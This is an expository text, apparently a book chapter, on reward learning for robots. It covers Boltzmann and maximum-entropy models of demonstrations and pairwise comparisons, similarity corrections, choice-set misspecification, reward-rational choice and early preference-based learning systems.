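The Pittsburgh map had no randomness, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. When actions have uncertain results, a trajectory also depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying exp(return) by the probability of the random outcomes along the trajectory, a version that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents. They derived it as an approximation, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same whatever the outcomes. Snoswell, Singh and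 Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call that argument heuristic and derive the same formula rigorously, as the distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics among all those with the right average counts.

A better derivation doesn't remove the formula's main defect, which is that it treats good luck as something a person can choose. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, a traveller can reach the goal by a safe route or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. If the goal is worth 1, the disaster is worth −100 and there is no discounting, the safe route has a weight of exp(1), the lucky shortcut has half that weight, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts that people take the shortcut one time in three, although the shortcut's expected return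 is −49.5.

This distorts the inferred reward as well as the prediction. Making the disaster worse hardly changes the one in three, because the unlucky trajectory already has almost no weight. If demonstrators always avoid the shortcut, the learner therefore has to attribute this to something other than the danger. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the problem to valuing an uncertain future by averaging the exponentials of its possible values, so that one very good outcome can outweigh many terrible ones. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the treatment of randomness among the method's main theoretical drawbacks.

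The original researchers fixed this problem in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). People act before they know how things will turn out, so in this model future states cannot influence earlier actions. The model goes back to choosing one action at a time and takes the ordinary average over random outcomes. In the example, the probability of the shortcut falls below 1 in 10²¹. Unlike Ramachandran and Amir's model, which assumes perfect behaviour after the current step, it allows for later mistakes too. If nothing is random, it gives exactly the same probabilities as the trajectory model. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts the same principle.

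### The maximum-entropy argument

The name "maximum entropy" refers to a justification of the Boltzmann formula quite different from Luce's axiom or Gumbel noise. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), measures how evenly they are spread. The principle of maximum entropy, proposed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to choose the most even distribution that agrees with what one knows, on the grounds that any other would add an assumption.

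Ziebart and colleagues took the average counts as known. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues give a version that applies to any choice set. They suppose a person falls short of the best option by ε on average, and look for the distribution with the highest entropy that meets this condition.

1. The probabilities must sum to one, and the average value Σ P(c) r(c) must equal the value of the best option minus ε.
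2. Attach a multiplier to each condition, β to the average and λ to the sum. At the maximum, the derivative for each option must be zero: −ln P(c) − 1 + β r(c) − λ = 0.
3. Solving for P(c) gives exp(β r(c)) times a constant that is the same for every option. The constant must make the probabilities sum to one, so it is one over the partition function.

The rationality coefficient is thus the multiplier on the average shortfall, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. For the three paths across the room, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.425. Other ways of choosing have the same average return but lower entropy:

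| Way of choosing | Path A | Path B | Path C | Average return | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.83 |
| Never picks C | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0 | 1.575 | 0.68 |
| Never picks B | 0.788 | 0 | 0.212 | 1.575 | 0.52 |

β is zero when the shortfall is 1, the value random choice produces here. If the shortfall is larger, β is negative and the person favours the worse paths.

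The argument justifies the Boltzmann formula as a default for someone who knows a person's average shortfall and nothing else. It isn't evidence that people choose this way, and anyone who knows more about the person should use a different distribution. Jeon and colleagues present the formula as a model of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. But someone who accepts any path with a return of at least 1 would, like the person in the second row of the table, never take path C. Even if their average shortfall were exactly 0.425, the Boltzmann formula would give the wrong probabilities for their choices. Jeon and colleagues call satisficing and the Boltzmann formula equivalent, which is true only if satisficing just means having a certain average shortfall.

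The derivation also takes the list of options as given. Entropy depends on what counts as a separate option, and there is no natural way to list the possible paths across a room.

### Adding up every trajectory

Even with an agreed list of possible trajectories, the partition function can have an enormous number of terms. A robot that chooses one of four actions at each of 20 steps has 4²⁰ possible action sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and the learner has to recompute the sum each time it changes the weights.

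In a small world, the learner can avoid listing every sequence. Many sequences pass through the same state at the same time, and from there they share the same possible continuations. The learner can therefore start at the last step and work backwards, computing for each state the total weight of everything that could follow. The total at the starting state is the partition function. On a grid of 400 cells, with four actions and 20 steps, this takes about 32,000 small calculations. Ziebart and colleagues used a calculation of this kind. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms computed the quantities needed for learning only approximately, and they supplied an exact algorithm that recovered rewards better in their experiments.

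The shortcut fails for a robot arm, whose joints can take a continuum of positions. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating the partition function the main computational challenge of the method and notes that exact calculation is practical only in small, discrete domains. Researchers have approximated it in several ways:

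- **Fewer trajectories.** Even with an efficient algorithm, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the taxi drivers' options to a class of "reasonably good paths" for speed. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sums over a limited number of feasible trajectories.
- **The neighbourhood of the demonstration.** Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the reward with a simpler local approximation. The demonstration then only has to be better than its neighbours, not the best trajectory anywhere.
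- **Weighted samples.** The learner draws trajectories from some distribution that is easy to sample, divides exp(return) for each by the probability of drawing it, and averages. This is importance sampling, which Gleave and Toyer describe in a method called guided cost learning. It works poorly if the samples miss the trajectories with high returns. The method also assumes that the environment is not random, so it gives up the repair for luck.

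The first approach changes the model as well as the calculation, because leaving trajectories out of the Boltzmann formula amounts to assuming that the person could not have chosen them.

### Near-copies and the red bus

With β = 1, the owner demonstrates A with probability 0.665 when there are three paths. If we add a fourth path, also with return 1, that crosses the same two rug cells as B but runs a few centimetres to one side, the probabilities become 0.534 for A, 0.197 for each version of B and 0.072 for C. Path A has not changed and the owner has gained no real alternative, yet the predicted probability of taking a worse path has risen from 0.335 to 0.466.

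The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example involved a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, but a later version with buses is better known. In that version, a commuter is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options must have probability one third. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would surely still drive half the time.

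Economists can often avoid the problem by treating all buses as one option. Trajectories are harder to group, because a robot arm can vary any movement slightly in countless ways, and some movements have far more near-copies than others. In an example from *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours, while a path through open space has many. The learner therefore treats a demonstration as weaker evidence in a crowded region, where the denominator contains many alternatives that are about as good, than in a sparse one.

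The action model avoids some of this by accident. In the example with three routes, it gave a probability of one half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the two that share a road. This matches Debreu's answer if those two differ by only a few metres, although Ziebart and colleagues count it as a defect. The model's probabilities depend on where the routes split, not on how similar they are.

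### A correction for similarity

Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

R(ξ) is the return. The function s is largest for two trajectories with the same features and falls towards zero as the features move apart. If B has one exact copy and nothing is similar to A or C, each version of B counts half and the probability of choosing A goes back to 0.665. The model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

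The experiment had 80 participants, recruited online, of whom three failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, left and right, plus a bad path through the obstacle. The other group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, of the same length as the original two short paths. In the first group, 47.5 percent went left. From this figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 percent of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts no change. In fact, 41 percent did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

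This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The second group had only 37 people, about 15 of whom went left. The significance test also treats the 23 percent as exact, although it is an estimate based on 19 of 40 choices in the first group. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08. The result is still in the direction Debreu's argument suggests, and it would be surprising if people treated three nearly identical paths as independent options. But the participants picked from paths on a screen instead of demonstrating one, so the study provides little evidence about which options people consider when they give demonstrations.

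Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of artificial demonstrations from each of the Boltzmann and LESS models, then tried to recover the reward with both. Each model was more accurate than the other on the demonstrations it had generated, so the benefit of LESS depends on people choosing as it predicts.

In a final experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues approximated the denominator with random samples of trajectories and measured how much the inferred reward varied between samples. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 or 100 sampled trajectories, but there was no difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could measure consistency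 but not accuracy.

### Guessing what the person could have done

Correcting for similarity still requires knowing which trajectories were available, which the learner never observes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a larger, cheaper one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

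The mistake can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose that a stiff joystick prevents the owner from steering the robot along A or B. The only possibilities are path C, with three detour steps, and a path D with five, which has a return of −2. The owner sensibly picks C. The learner is considering two rewards, one in which each detour step costs 1 and one in which it earns 1, with the rest of the reward known. What it infers depends on the choice set it assumes:

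| Assumed choice set | Probability of C if detours cost 1 | Probability of C if detours earn 1 | The evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D (correct) | 0.881 | 0.119 | Detours cost 1, by 7.4 to 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.090 | 0.876 | Detours earn 1, by 9.7 to 1 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.089 | 0.117 | Detours earn 1, by 1.3 to 1 |

In the second row, the owner appears to have chosen the longest path over two shorter ones, and the learner infers that the owner likes detours.

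Freedman and colleagues measured such effects in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best trajectory from one randomly chosen set, and the robot interpreted the choice using another. They then compared the return the robot earned with what it would have earned had it assumed the correct set:

| Best trajectory available to | Robot's assumed set | Average loss of return |
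|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Too small | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Too large | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Robot only | Too large | 0.228 |
| Robot only | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest of which, 24.7, makes up about half the total over 24 trials. In these cases, as with the joystick, the person's best available option is the worst one in the robot's set.

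The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would pick the same trajectory from either set. The expected loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Real people do not consider random sets of trajectories. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, as someone who takes the word "goal" literally might. The robot also considered a trajectory that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and treated it as an option the person had rejected. Including this one trajectory lowered the robot's return by 0.666.

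Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, because it makes the worst reversals less likely. Adding path D to the joystick example, for instance, reduces the evidence for the wrong reward from 9.7:1 to 1.3:1. But a larger set also contains more near-copies, which change the probabilities under the plain Boltzmann formula even when the person could have chosen every one of them.

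## The choice between two trajectories

A learner that interprets demonstrations has to guess which trajectories the person could have produced. If the person instead picks the better of two trajectories shown on a screen, the learner doesn't have to guess, because the choice set is those two trajectories.

### The formula for two options

With only A and B in the choice set, the Boltzmann formula becomes:

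P(A | {A, B}) = exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two trajectories. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · R(A)) gives:

P(A | {A, B}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

The probability of choosing the first trajectory over the second is the logistic function of β times the first trajectory's return minus the second's. This is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths exp(β · R), where R is a trajectory's return. If the returns are 2 and 1 and β = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.731.

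The denominator no longer sums over all trajectories. For the robot that chooses one of four actions at each of 20 steps, it shrinks from 1.1 trillion terms to two. The learner adds up the rewards along each of the two recorded trajectories and subtracts one total from the other. This no longer requires a list of what else the robot could have done, a model of how the room responds to its actions, or the best trajectory. Near-copies of a trajectory can't distort the result unless they are shown in the comparison. The returns, the noise and β have the same roles as before.

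Any reward that the two trajectories share cancels out. Paths A and B both reach the goal, so the probability of choosing A is 0.731 whether the goal is worth 3 or 300, and the choice gives no information about the goal's value. Badly chosen comparisons can therefore be nearly useless. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, simulated a robot in grids with lava, where touching lava carried by far the largest penalty. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so random comparisons taught the robot less than random uses of an emergency stop, which tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

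Chance is also less of a problem for the two-option formula, because an annotator comparing two recordings can see how each turned out and choose the lucky one. A demonstrator can't choose a lucky outcome in advance, so *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* models demonstrations one action at a time. If one recording shows a risky shortcut that happened to reach the goal, the other shows the safe route, and both have the same return, the model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to choose either. But an annotator who considers the shortcut reckless may choose the safe route, and the learner will then treat that judgment of the decision as evidence that the safe route has a higher return.

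### One person, two choice sets

The logistic function gives path A the same probability, 0.731, that Luce's axiom gave it when path C was unavailable. The two agree for any number of trajectories, because all trajectories in the full choice set share one partition function, which cancels when we divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. In principle, a researcher could estimate the probability of choosing A over B without asking for any comparisons, by watching many demonstrations, keeping only those that follow A or B, and calculating the fraction that follow A.

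This equality lets a learner use a single reward function, and possibly a single β, for both comparisons and demonstrations. It is an assumption about people, and the red bus objection is a reason to doubt it for large choice sets with many similar trajectories. But the two-option formula can be right even if the formula for demonstrations is wrong, so a good fit to comparisons wouldn't show that the demonstration formula is right.

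Checking the assumption is awkward with ordinary data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical test of Luce's axiom needs choices from every possible choice set, and the test of whether log-odds add up needs choices from every pair. Actual datasets usually contain neither, so they derive a condition that applies to any collection of choice sets. A robot's dataset of a few demonstrations and some of the possible pairs is one such collection.

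### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues extend the same reasoning to many other things people do around robots. Their formalism, called reward-rational choice, has three parts:

- **A choice set C**, containing the options the person chose from.
- **A grounding function ψ**, which converts each option into a trajectory, or into a probability distribution over trajectories.
- **A Boltzmann chooser**, who picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))). If ψ(c) is a distribution, r(ψ(c)) is its average return.

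A reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, but people often respond with something other than a trajectory, such as a sentence or a push. The grounding function maps each response to a distribution over trajectories. For example, it maps the instruction "avoid the rug" to an even distribution over all the trajectories that stay off the rug.

When an owner decides whether to press a robot's off switch, the owner is comparing two trajectories, even though nobody has displayed them side by side. Suppose the robot is following path B and has reached the edge of the rug. If the owner does nothing, the robot completes path B, with a return of 1. If the owner presses the switch, the robot stands at the edge of the rug until time runs out, with a return of 0. If β is 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 0.269. If the penalty for each rug cell were 2 instead of 1, path B would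 have a return of −1 and the probability would be 0.731. A press is therefore evidence that the rug penalty is higher than the robot's estimate.

For demonstrations and comparisons, the options already are trajectories, so the grounding function leaves them unchanged. They differ only in the choice set:

| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | The two trajectories displayed | Every trajectory the person could have produced |
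| How the learner knows the set | Explicit: the learner or its designer chose it | Implicit: the learner assumes it |
| If the person never errs | The chosen trajectory has at least the return of the other | The demonstrated trajectory has at least the return of every other |
| Terms in the denominator | Two | One for each possible trajectory |

An explicit choice set protects the learner from the worst errors about which options the person had. The stiff joystick that misled the learner about detours would not mislead it here, because the owner can choose A over C on a screen without steering.

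But displaying an option doesn't guarantee that the person considers it. An annotator who watches one clip carefully and only glances at the other is in much the same position as the peanut shopper described by Freedman and colleagues. Explicit choice sets also depend on who selects the options. If both trajectories are bad, the annotator can only pick the less bad one, whereas a demonstrator can show something better.

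Later papers that use the formalism all treat a comparison as a choice between the two trajectories, with the identity grounding, but they differ on demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) keeps the original choice set for demonstrations, which contains all trajectories. Larian and colleagues use a separate choice set for each step, containing the actions available there, which brings back the difference between the trajectory model and the action model.

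The formalism organises models rather than revealing something new about people, and reviewers for the NeurIPS conference initially wondered whether the paper by Jeon and colleagues was more than a literature review. An idea called meta-choice helped persuade them that it was. When a person can respond in several ways, the kind of response they choose is also evidence. An owner who switches the robot off instead of nudging it onto a better path probably thought that no available nudge would have been good enough.

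### Cutting the space of rewards

Comparisons have a geometric interpretation if the return is a weighted sum of counts. Let g be the value of reaching the goal, u the penalty for a rug cell and d the penalty for a detour step. Path A then has return g − d, path B has g − 2u and path C has g − 3d. Each reward function is a point in a three-dimensional space with coordinates g, u and d.

An owner who never makes mistakes chooses A over B only if g − d is at least g − 2u, which simplifies to d ≤ 2u. The points where d = 2u form a plane through the origin. The reward functions compatible with the answer lie on this plane or on one side of it, in a region called a half-space. The learner can discard the rest.

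The first comparison cuts the space in half. Reversing the sign of all three weights moves any point not on the plane to the opposite side, so if a reward function and its reverse are equally likely at the start, each side has half the probability. Later comparisons cut the remaining region and may remove much more or much less than half of it. For example, if the owner also chooses A over C, d can't be negative, and only a wedge remains.

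A demonstration of A removes all the rewards that the two comparisons remove, along with those that comparing A to any other path the owner could have taken would remove. Some of those paths never reach the goal, so a demonstration can also show that the goal is worth reaching. In Jeon and colleagues' own rug example, the comparison removes only the rewards that make driving on the rug good, while the demonstration also removes those that make the goal bad.

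*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in terms of information. A comparison provides at most one bit, which is what a learner gains by ruling out half of a set of equally likely candidates. Ten perfect answers to perfectly chosen questions would leave about a thousandth of the candidates. A demonstration can provide more than one bit because it has more than two possible outcomes.

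When β is finite, reward functions on both sides of the plane remain possible. The learner multiplies the probability of each reward function by the logistic function of β(2u − d). With β = 1, this factor is 0.5 on the plane, 0.731 where A's return is one unit higher than B's, and 0.269 where it is one unit lower. Far from the plane on the side where B's return is higher, the factor approaches 0 but never reaches it.

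This matters as soon as the owner makes a mistake. Suppose the owner chooses A over B, then sees the same pair again and chooses B. A learner that assumes error-free choice must discard every reward except those on the plane where the two paths are exactly equal. Under the noisy model, the two answers together have probability 0.25 on the plane and 0.197 under the true reward, so a learner using that model leans only slightly towards the paths being equal and can easily recover with further answers. A wrong answer to a question asked only once is more dangerous for the learner that assumes error-free choice, because it permanently rules out the true reward and nothing in the data reveals the problem.

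Noise can even help if the learner has enough answers. Suppose each detour step carries a penalty of 1 and each rug cell a penalty of either 1 or 5. A perfect annotator chooses A over B in both cases, however often the learner repeats the question. A noisy annotator with β = 1 chooses B 27 percent of the time if the rug penalty is 1 and about once in 8,100 times if it is 5, so the learner can estimate the size of the difference from the frequency of mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that with unlimited data, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons determine the reward more closely than noiseless ones. They also warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will infer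 the wrong magnitudes.

### Updating on three candidate rewards

A small calculation shows how differently the learner treats a comparison and a demonstration that both favour path A. Suppose that it considers three reward functions equally likely: the original one, one in which the rug is free, and one in which detours are free. Reaching the goal earns 3 under all of them, and β is 1. The last two columns give the probability that the owner chooses A over B, and that the owner demonstrates A when A, B and C are available:

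| Candidate reward | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | A chosen over B | A demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| Free rug | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.259 |
| Free detours | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.468 |

Because the priors are equal, Bayes' rule here amounts to dividing each figure by its column's total. For the comparison, the total is 1.881, so the original reward gets 0.731 / 1.881, or 0.389. The table below gives the probabilities after this and other evidence:

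| Evidence | Original | Free rug | Free detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 0.389 | 0.143 | 0.468 |
| A demonstrated | 0.478 | 0.186 | 0.336 |
| A chosen over B, then over C | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.333 |
| A chosen over B, and A demonstrated | 0.502 | 0.072 | 0.426 |

The comparison and the demonstration are both evidence against the free rug, but they support different conclusions about detours. After the comparison, the candidate with free detours is the most probable, because making detours free widens A's lead over B from one unit to two. After the demonstration, the original reward is the most probable, because if detours were free, path C would be as good as A, and the owner would have been just as likely to demonstrate it. The comparison can't show this because it didn't include C.

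The question in the first row barely tests whether detours lower the reward, so the learner hasn't made an error there. If it asks a second question and the owner also chooses A over C, the probabilities come within about 0.01 of those after the demonstration, so in this small world one demonstration is about as informative as two comparisons.

A learner that assumed error-free choice would learn the same thing from the comparison as from the demonstration. It would discard the free rug and keep the other two candidates, since A is still one of the best paths if detours are free.

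The first row also shows that exaggerating the gap makes a reward fit a single answer better. A fourth candidate, in which each rug cell lowers the reward by 10, would give the choice of A over B a probability of nearly 1, higher than under the other three. Learners therefore need a prior or a limit on the size of the weights. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, restrict the weights to a ball of radius one.

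The last row combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues propose the same rule for any mixture of feedback, with a separate choice set and β for each item. The rule assumes that the owner's responses are independent once the reward is fixed. If, for example, the owner chose A on the screen only because they remembered just demonstrating it, multiplying the probabilities would count the same evidence twice.

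### Which evidence is worth more

A comparison can be more informative than a demonstration, even though a demonstration is a choice from a larger set. In the three-reward example, which one is more informative depends on β and on the pair being compared. At β = 1, a demonstration provides 0.34 bits on average, while comparing A and B provides 0.22 and comparing B and C provides 0.42. At β = 5, the demonstration provides 1.09 bits and the best comparison provides 0.90.

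Path A causes the reversal. Its return is nearly the same under all three candidates (2, 2 and 3), so a noisy demonstrator who takes it reveals little about which candidate is right. A question about B and C leaves out A and has the owner choose between the two paths whose returns differ most across the candidates. When the owner is reliable, leaving out A matters less, and the demonstrator's wider choice of paths becomes an advantage.

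*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports the same pattern in simulated grids. With the same β for both kinds of feedback, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration when β was low, and less informative when β was high. In practice, β probably differs between the two. In a small study with seven people, users answered comparisons almost perfectly, but their demonstrations were poor enough that estimating a separate β for the demonstrations improved the inferred reward. Steering a robot is often harder than judging its behavior, but the demonstration controls in this study were deliberately slippery, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other interfaces.

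### Mixing demonstrations and comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner should switch between demonstrations and comparisons. They built eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing, each with ten pairs of start and goal positions. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each cell the robot crossed. One version of the learner could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third either. In each of ten rounds, the learner made the request expected to shrink the set of remaining rewards the most. The researchers averaged the results over 50 different true rewards.

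Demonstrations shrank the set quickly at first and then stopped helping much, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed it further. The learner with both ended up with a smaller set than the one with only demonstrations, and the robot lost less return on the test grids. It also needed fewer rounds than the learner with only comparisons. It did best by requesting demonstrations early and comparisons later.

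The paper's formalism is built around noisy choice, but the simulated person in this experiment never made a mistake, so each response eliminated rewards outright. This amounts to an infinite β, which gives demonstrations their greatest advantage, so their early lead might shrink or vanish with real people. The selection rule also favoured demonstrations slightly, because it scored a comparison by its worst possible answer and a demonstration by its average result. Each request counted as one round, although a person can usually answer several comparisons in the time it takes to give one demonstration.

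More generally, comparisons have an advantage later because they can also rank the trajectories that are not best. An error-free demonstration shows only which trajectory is best from a given starting point, so repeating it adds nothing. In the room with three paths, for example, perfect demonstrations cannot distinguish a rug cell with a penalty of 1 from one with a penalty of 5, however many are given. A comparison of B and C can, because B is better than C if the penalty is 1 and much worse if it is 5.

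Larian and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear rewards and error-free choice. With unlimited data from one environment, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, provided there are at least three trajectories. With only two, the best demonstration and the only comparison impose the same condition. When they allowed just five responses of each type in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest set, as in the early rounds of the older experiment. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback with a neural network, also finds demonstrations and comparisons complementary. Its reward estimates from demonstrations had low uncertainty only along the expert's paths. Its estimates from comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to places that trajectories merely passed through often.

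Bıyık and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that starting with demonstrations is at least as informative as asking questions first. The demonstrations provide the same information whenever they arrive, but a learner that already has them can choose better questions. The argument is convincing for a single question but less so for a series, because their learner picks each question without planning ahead, and a question that is best now can leave worse options for later.

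Even if the conclusion holds for a whole series, it concerns only the order in which to use demonstrations and comparisons that the learner will collect anyway. It doesn't show that the learner should request a demonstration next. So *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* can reject "demonstrations first" as a general rule without contradicting the theorem. Its learner chooses which kind of feedback to request, and a noisy demonstrator may not be worth asking.

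The order of the data does not affect the result of a Bayesian update, because the same probabilities are multiplied either way. But order can matter a great deal when a learner trains on one kind of data and then the other. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes this sequential training as typical and says it works well in practice, but warns that the learner may forget, or never use, information that appears only in the demonstrations.

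## Early systems that learned from trajectory comparisons, and how they chose their questions

Researchers had been training machines from comparisons for at least 14 years when Jeon and colleagues described a comparison as a Boltzmann choice between two trajectories. Most early systems did not use the Boltzmann formula. Some assumed that people never make mistakes, and others modelled mistakes with a different curve. Most also had to choose which two trajectories to show, a practical problem that doesn't arise with demonstrations.

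### Comparisons without a model of mistakes

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) replaced the demonstrator with an evaluator who can tell which of two policies is better but cannot perform the task or write down a reward. Their simulated robots had to carry victims out of a building, with penalties for walking, crossing doors and using stairs. If the three penalties must sum to one, the possible combinations form a triangle. For each pair of corners, the learner finds the best policy at each corner and asks the evaluator to compare the two. It uses an answer to cut off part of the triangle, then repeats the process with the corners of the remaining region until the answers add nothing new.

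This took between 3 and 28 questions, depending on the robot and the true penalties. A robot that could neither open doors nor climb stairs needed only three, because the penalties for doors and stairs made no difference to its best policy. For the same reason, it learned almost nothing about those penalties, and a more capable robot that reused the learned reward performed worse than it could have. The evaluator was a program that never made mistakes, as the method requires.

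Human annotators are much less consistent. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward for conversation from 1,260 recorded dialogues in which one person tried to be a good listener. Two annotators rated the dialogues on a seven-point scale. A strict annotator may give a 3 where a generous one gives a 6, so the researchers kept only the order of each pair. They looked for a reward that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. This objective counts errors and doesn't assign a probability to an answer, so it is not an early logistic model. The researchers left out pairs with ratings less than two points apart, yet the two annotators agreed on the order of only 63 percent of the rest, when guessing would give 50 percent.

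Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published two systems, in 2011 and 2012, that learned from a person's ranking of whole robot behaviours. The 2012 system always compares a new trajectory with the best one so far, so the person has only one new trajectory to watch each time. It uses a ranking support vector machine, which looks for a scoring rule that places each preferred item above its rival by a clear margin. The algorithm can tolerate some violations, but it does not model how often people err. In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag acknowledge that the 2012 system did not account for noise in the answers.

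### A probit, a ramp and an exponential

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, did model mistakes in 2012, but they had no reward function. They assumed that the expert has an unknown target policy in mind. The learner shows two short trajectories from the same starting state, and the expert tends to prefer the one closer to what the target policy would have done:

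P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = Φ((d(ξ₂) − d(ξ₁)) / σ)

Here d(ξ) is the average distance between trajectory ξ and the trajectories that the target policy would produce from the same start. The distance between two trajectories is the sum of their differences in state and action at each step. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise, so this is a probit model.

Because the response model measures closeness to the target policy, a trajectory that improves on the policy counts as worse than an exact imitation of it. This didn't matter in the experiments because Wilson and colleagues had designed nearly optimal target policies by hand. Their expert was a program that knew the target policy and made random mistakes according to the formula above. The experiments therefore show that the learner works when the response model is right, but they aren't evidence that people respond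 this way.

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues went back to scoring trajectories by a weighted sum of features, and modelled mistakes with a straight line. If the better trajectory is ahead by z, the person prefers it with probability 1/2 + z/(2δ), up to a gap of δ, beyond which the person is always right. The learner doesn't know δ, so it averages over every value between 0 and a limit M:

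P(better trajectory preferred) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / z)), for z between 0 and M

At a gap of half of M, the probability is 0.92. The curve resembles a logistic or probit curve, except that it reaches 1 at a gap of M. A mistake about a gap larger than M would therefore make the learner rule out the true reward, as it would for a learner that assumes no errors.

The researchers tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot, and they answered the questions themselves. In all five runs, the robot learned to reach its target within five answers. In one run, a wrong answer to the third question made the robot's behavior worse, but it recovered one question later.

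Their simulations also showed that a learner's assumption about an expert's reliability can affect how many mistakes the expert makes. A fairly reliable expert made more errors when the learner assumed it was unreliable, because the learner updated its beliefs cautiously and kept showing poor trajectories that were hard to tell apart. When the learner assumed the same expert was reliable, it soon showed better trajectories, and the expert's error rate fell quickly.

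The exponential appeared in 2016 in a poster by Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. They gave each trajectory x a cost c(x), which acts as a negative return, and made the probability of choosing x proportional to exp(−γ · c(x)). For two trajectories, this is the logistic model, with γ in the role of β.

A second version added the answer "I am not sure" or "About Equal". Its probability is highest when the two costs are the same, so a hesitant answer is evidence that they are close:

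- The weight of choosing x over y is exp(−γ · (c(x) − c(y))).
- The weight of the unsure answer is exp(−(c(x) − c(y))² / ε²), where ε sets how wide a gap still leaves the person unsure.

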